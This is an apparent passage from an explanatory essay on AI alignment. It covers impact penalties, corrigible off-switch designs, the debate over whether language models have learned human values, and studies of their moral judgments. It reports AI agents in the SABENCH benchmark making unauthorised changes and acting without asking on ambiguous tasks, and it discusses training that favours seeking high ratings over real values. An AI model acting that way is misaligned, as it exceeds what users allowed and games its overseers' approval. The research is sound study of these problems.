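The baseline also affects whether an agent undoes its own work. If the baseline is never having acted, an agent that earns its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt may then put it back, so that it breaks as it would have done anyway. If each action is instead compared with doing nothing at that moment, the agent has no reason to put the vase back. But an agent that opens the front door to go to the shops then has no reason to close it, even if the wind will knock over a vase indoors. We want the agent to close the door but not to put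 the vase back. Lindner and colleagues suggest a causal test that does not mention values: the agent should leave the consequences of a completed task alone and may offset its other effects. This would keep the agent from hiding the pink cars from their owners, but also from stopping the nanomachines, because their multiplying is a consequence of the completed paint job.

A chemical plant illustrates the problem with measuring deviation. Suppose the AI that runs the plant receives a penalty for the mass of waste it releases, and it can choose between two processes with the same output. One releases ten tonnes of oxygen and the other releases one tonne of poison. The AI will choose the poison. Changing $\lambda$ does not help, because a high value makes the AI close the plant, and at any lower value the poison still carries the smaller penalty.

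### How much information about values does a measure need?

Impact measures were meant to protect people when value learning fails, so they may seem pointless if they need values themselves. Turner once argued, in a list of criteria he no longer endorses, that a robust value-sensitive measure would amount to a solution to alignment, since an AI that maximised the measure's negation would be aligned. As he noted, this assumes that the measure distinguishes good changes from bad ones. A measure of size alone would give a high score both to a cure for every disease and to a plague, so neither maximising nor minimising it would produce an aligned AI. A complete goal would also have to rank enormous changes correctly, whereas a penalty only has to keep the agent away from them.

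Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, argue that a measure of low impact needs some values, but fewer and less disputed ones than human values as a whole. In an example they take from Armstrong, an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. A measure based only on the mass displaced would treat killing everyone on Earth as trivial by comparison. But a low-impact measure has to be accurate mainly for small impacts, and it can safely overestimate. It can also use proxies, such as the disappearance of the moon, which would be a reliable sign of trouble even if nobody cared about the moon for its own sake.

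The earlier toy example shows how much the freedom to overestimate can save. Naming exactly the 50 variables that people care about, out of 1,000, took 282 bits. Suppose instead that any list of 250 will do as long as it includes those 50. The information needed falls to about

$$\log_2\frac{\binom{1000}{50}}{\binom{250}{50}} \approx 106 \text{ bits}$$

The price is that the AI also avoids changing 200 variables that nobody minds about.

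Naiff and Goel also expect people to agree more about impact than about value. Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful, though they would have disagreed about whether it was good. Where people disagree about impact, Naiff and Goel suggest counting an act as impactful if it is impactful to anyone. This would protect the frozen brain, since some people think destroying it would be a serious loss. But taken literally, the rule would also let one person who hated yellow lights stop the AI from ever switching one on, which could make the AI as useless as the machine Shah describes.

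Armstrong agrees that the problem is easier than specifying human values in full, but he thinks choosing suitable utility functions is much harder than the rest of the work on low impact. He says people of all political and moral persuasions would tell a low-impact agent not to smash vases needlessly and not to worry about convection currents. Krakovna was less certain that learning the necessary preferences would be easier than value learning in general, but she thought a separate term for impact could make an AI's goals easier for people to interpret.

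A designer can also ask less of the impact measure. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes it one of five ranked objectives for an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, the agent defers to people, keeps its off-switch working, tells the truth, avoids impact and does its task. The weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a failure higher on the list. The impact penalty adapts Turner's method to an agent that is unsure what state the world is in:

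$$\frac{|\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + \dots + |\Delta_k|}{k}$$

Each of $k$ auxiliary goals gives every state of the world a score. $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the score the agent expects on goal $i$ given its beliefs before it acts and given its beliefs afterwards.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a one-round game, and extends the result to many rounds with a bounded chance of failure. The proofs don't require any particular auxiliary goals, but they assume that the goals are diverse, that the task reward is bounded, and that any objectives the agent learns from data are learned with limited error. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi also assumes that shutting the agent down does no harm on average, and that a vigilant human always shuts it down when letting it act would be worse in expectation. Much of the information about values then comes from the human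 who decides whether to shut the agent down. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) brings such judgements into the penalty by replacing Turner's auxiliary goals with scores from overseers such as smaller AI models.

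## Have language models learned these concepts from human writing?

A large language model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Much of that text records people's opinions and judgments, such as complaints about landlords, court rulings, and arguments over whether a joke was cruel. A model can better predict how a diner will finish the sentence "we waited two hours for our food, which was" if it has learned how long people think a restaurant may keep them waiting. Yudkowsky's argument concerns a learner with a detailed factual model of the world and some labelled cases. A language model is trained on facts together with people's evaluations, which far outnumber the 20,000 labels in the toy example.

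Text also helps with the rare cases that a set of labelled examples would miss. People write about unusual events far more often than the events occur, and about some that have never occurred. For example, training data from the public internet probably includes both sides of the dispute over frozen brains.

### Barnett's argument and the replies

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to argue that part of the alignment problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected. He distinguishes understanding human values from what the field calls value identification, which means producing a function that people can use to find out how good or bad any outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide this function, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about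 them or stay silent. GPT-4 answers ethical questions about as sensibly as an average person, and people can check its answers. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was bad and treat the replies as an adequate "human value function". He does not claim that GPT-4 has solved the further problem of getting an AI to care about that function.

Much of the post is about what researchers at Yudkowsky's institute used to say. In a 2017 talk, one of them, Nate Soares, described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, because Mickey's instruction left out other things he cares about. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such a task. The institute's researchers may have expected machines to master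 language only just before they became dangerous, which would have been too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the AI's preferences, and that getting it into the AI's predictions helps only as much as smoother ball bearings would help someone build a perpetual-motion machine. He later made the same point in a preface he added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay about a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building.

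Other commenters asked how much a good judge of outcomes would help. One side argued that human values could now be described very briefly, as "call GPT and ask it what's good". A critic answered that "phone a random stranger and ask what's good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. The first side replied that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model could be part of the system making the decision.

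Another commenter argued that a shorter description of human values doesn't help if the descriptions of all other goals get shorter too. Suppose training favours simple goals, giving a goal with an $L$-bit description a weight of $2^{-L}$. If "do what people value" takes 60 bits and "get high ratings from people" takes 50, training favours the second by a factor of $2^{10}$, or about 1,000. If a better model of the world cut 40 bits from both descriptions, the factor would not change. Real training is much less tidy, but the example shows how an AI could come to represent human values very well without becoming any more likely to adopt them.

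The wording of the Arbital entry on value-laden concepts supports Barnett on one point: the difficulty was partly about learning the concepts, not only about making an AI care about them. The entry's definition concerns whether an agent can reliably *determine* what belongs in a category. It also warns that people may underestimate the difficulty of "training AIs to perceive the same boundary", and that "bad impact" may be hard to identify through training cases or communication.

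The entry also discusses motivation. An AI that can predict exactly what a poison will do to someone will not hold back unless it has some aversion to that result. Yudkowsky's institute distinguished understanding from motivation well before GPT-4. Its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes, observes that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not suddenly decide that contraceptives are abhorrent.

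The entry's warnings about learning also apply only to an AI that doesn't already understand complicated human values, or that has only a small or incomplete set of training cases. Language models mostly don't fit either description, so their success doesn't refute the reasoning, but it does make it less relevant to systems built this way. The entry also says that an AI that gains common sense about facts won't necessarily gain common sense about evaluations. That is still true, although in practice language models have gained a good deal of both together.

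### What models know about "reasonable"

A language model could give sensible answers to ethical questions by drawing on memorised textbooks, so Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, looked for cases where ordinary people disagree with the textbooks. Arbel repeated three published experiments on legal judgments with language models instead of people, and collected nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. Each session started with no memory of the others, so a model could not adjust its answers to fit those it gave in other sessions. In the main condition, the model played a particular person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner who leans Democrat.

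In the first experiment, somebody causes an accident after failing to take a precaution. Legal textbooks stress whether the precaution was worth its cost, and treat common practice only as evidence. The legal scholar Christopher Jaeger had found that ordinary people care much more about whether others take the precaution. In the second experiment, from Roseanna Sommers, a customer buys something mainly for the reward points and plans to give the product away. A shop clerk lies about either the product or the points. People said the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, yet they also said the customer had consented more in that case.

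| Change in the story | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution is common (90% take it) instead of rare (10%): negligence, 21-point scale | +5.0 | +9.7 |
| Precaution is worth its cost: negligence, 21-point scale | +1.1 (could be chance) | +4.4 |
| Lie is about points instead of the product: importance to customer, 7-point scale | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| Lie is about points instead of the product: consent, 7-point scale | +1.04 | +0.35 |

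The models reproduced the direction of every effect, including the odd result about consent. In the third experiment, a company promises no fees but hides a $2.99 fee in the small print. All eight models rated it likely that a court would enforce the fee, rated it less likely that the customer had consented, and gave the fee its lowest rating for fairness. People's ratings follow the same order.

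These tests measure knowledge, specifically whether a model can predict how ordinary people apply a concept. The models did well at identifying which considerations matter to people but worse at estimating how much each one matters. Cost influenced their judgments of negligence about four times as much as it influenced people's, which could change the verdict when cost and common practice point in opposite directions. The models may have seen the original studies in training, but if they had only been repeating published results, they would probably have matched the effect sizes more closely.

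*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, by Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 quantities, including the 13 from Tobia's experiments. About half the people answered what amount would be reasonable, and the others answered what amount would be ideal. The models answered only what would be reasonable, 20 times per question. The questions included how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, and how many weeks police may track a suspect's car without a warrant.

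The models' answers were generally close to the average human answer, but they varied much less than people's and leaned towards governments and companies. They were also closer to the answers of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these demographic patterns suggestive and ask for more research. If they hold up, a model can predict roughly what people find reasonable but be more accurate for some groups than for others. Someone would then still have to choose whose views count as "what people care about", even if the model were trained on more text.

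### How steady the judgments are

A model's knowledge of a boundary is less useful if its answers change with details that shouldn't matter. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) tested for such changes in 12,000 conversations with two small models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The user spent four messages discussing work as a judge, debt collector, casino pit boss or one of 17 other professionals, without expressing a moral opinion. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one act seemed, from 0 to 100.

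Gemini's ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly changed with the user's profession. Ratings for breaking the law varied more. The gap between the professions with the harshest and most lenient ratings was 22 points for Gemini and 36 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini even rated breaking the law as worse than killing, especially when the user was someone like a judge or a debt collector.

Some of this movement may be sensible. "Breaking the law" covers everything from jaywalking to arson, and a model might imagine different offences when talking to a debt collector and a community organiser. But that does not explain why it would judge any of these offences worse than killing. The study measures how stable judgments are in two small models that answer without reasoning first, so stronger models may do better.

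Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradictions in as many as 78% of comparisons, but that figure comes from a small sample about a single dilemma. They gave three small open models four moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, they wrote three prompts in the style of each of three ethical traditions, for a total of 108 runs. They then translated the answers into formal logic and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. The 78% is seven of nine pairs about a dilemma in which someone tells a dying mother with dementia that her late husband is at the grocery store. Across all four dilemmas, the rate for prompts about duties and rules was 25%.

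The published example also shows less inconsistency than the percentage suggests. Nokhiz and colleagues asked the Llama model twice whether "this" is morally correct, once with an argument that lying to the mother violates a duty, and once with an argument that telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above protecting her. The model answered both times that the matter is complex and that compassion may justify the lie. The researchers counted the answers as conflicting because one bases correctness on motives and consequences, and the other on a duty to weigh honesty against harm. Many readers would see two cautious answers that roughly agree. The study is at best weak evidence of unstable judgment.

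### Can a model fill the gaps?

Some instability might come from values themselves. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome gaps and errors in their training text because true statements are interconnected. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) illustrates the idea with a noughts-and-crosses grid containing a single X. If the X is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, then it can't be in the right-hand column. A learner can work out that last fact from the others, so nobody has to record it.

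Queloz doubts that values are connected in this way. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams hold that people have many distinct values that conflict and share no common scale. Someone who values honesty and kindness may tell a friend the truth about a bad novel, but it doesn't follow that they should tell a dying mother the truth about her husband. If the pluralists are right, a moral case missing from a model's training text is harder to infer than a missing fact about geography. Barnett's value function would also be harder to interpret, since a function that scores every outcome puts all values on one scale.

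The studies above fit this argument only in part. Moral ratings were more consistent for killing than for breaking the law, as one would expect if values conflict more over breaking the law. But in the study of contradictions, a dilemma about whether to fund busy or small libraries, which sets fairness against efficiency, produced no conflicts under the duty-based prompts. Arbel's results don't test the argument directly. A model can learn from many examples how people judge a common situation, even if those judgments don't form a system.

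A better test is to train a model on one kind of moral case and try it on others. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using a small model that had learned only to be helpful and gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a written list of principles, the constitution, and developers then train on the rewritten answers. The method relies on the knowledge at issue here, because the principles are in ordinary language and the model doing the rewriting has to work out what they imply for a particular request.

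Del Pinal and colleagues wrote four constitutions, three drawing on major ethical theories and one requiring the AI to serve human authority. They trained each model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten answers to harmful requests. In the narrow version, all 500 harmful requests came from one category, either harassment or illegal acts, and the researchers removed any that also belonged to a second category held back for testing.

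Every narrowly trained model became much safer in all categories, including the one held back. Even the worst of them gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original model. This tests conduct, but only what a model writes when someone asks for something harmful. The result counts against the simplest form of Yudkowsky's worry about narrow training cases. Here the rule the model learned mostly extended in the direction people wanted, probably because the model already had a broad notion of harmful requests from its earlier training.

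This result counts less against Queloz. As the researchers acknowledge, the main ethical theories tend to agree about the requests in this safety test, so a model could do well without resolving any conflict between values. The researchers also asked the models about 360 statements of moral belief. Training on consequentialist answers, which judge acts by their results, made the models agree more with utilitarian statements and less with statements about absolute duties. Training on duty-based answers did the reverse. So the models did fill gaps, but within a single theory that philosophers had designed to be systematic. Queloz's doubt is about the values of ordinary people, who mostly don't live by one theory.

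### Acting within permission

An AI agent that can send emails and edit calendars may cause side effects while carrying out a harmless request. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABENCH, a set of 201 office tasks that measures one kind of side effect. For each task the designers list the changes that the user's request permits. Writing $W$ for the set of changes the agent actually makes, its "collateral damage" is

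$$CD = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

Here $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user has authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few bookkeeping changes. The symbol $\setminus$ means "leaving out", so any change that remains is a violation. If someone asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage and it also comments on the company's internal ticket, the comment is a violation. Some requests are ambiguous, such as "Forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two emails with that subject. In these tasks the agent may not change anything until it has asked which email the user means.

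Eleven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each attempted every task. Newer models have since replaced those three. Violations occurred in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous tasks made up less than a quarter of the set but produced more than half of the violations. The violation rate was 38.8% on these tasks and 8.4% on the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overall rate, 5.5%, and Qwen 3.5 Plus had the highest, 25.9%.

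SABENCH tests conduct, but it scores breaches of authorisation, a narrower category than harmful or important impact. An unrequested comment on a ticket counts as a violation even if everyone finds it useful, while an email the user requested never counts, however much damage it does. The violation rate therefore does not measure how often harm occurs, although about half of the violations did reach someone outside the workspace. The designers have already decided what each request permits, so the scoring program can identify violations without a measure of what matters.

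Yudkowsky suggests that an AI should keep its side effects small and check any that remain with a person, which works only if the AI stops to ask. Every model in SABENCH had instructions to ask a short question when a request was ambiguous, but even the most careful model went ahead without asking in 20% of the ambiguous tasks.

It is unclear whether the models failed to detect the ambiguity or detected it and guessed anyway. They acted without asking in 10.6% of ambiguous tasks where the item in question stood alone, and in 76.1% where it belonged to something like an email thread or a series of meetings. This difference suggests that many of them missed the ambiguity. A researcher could check by showing the same model the same two emails in a fresh session and asking whether the request is clear. If the model answers that it isn't, it could recognise the ambiguity but still acted without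 asking.
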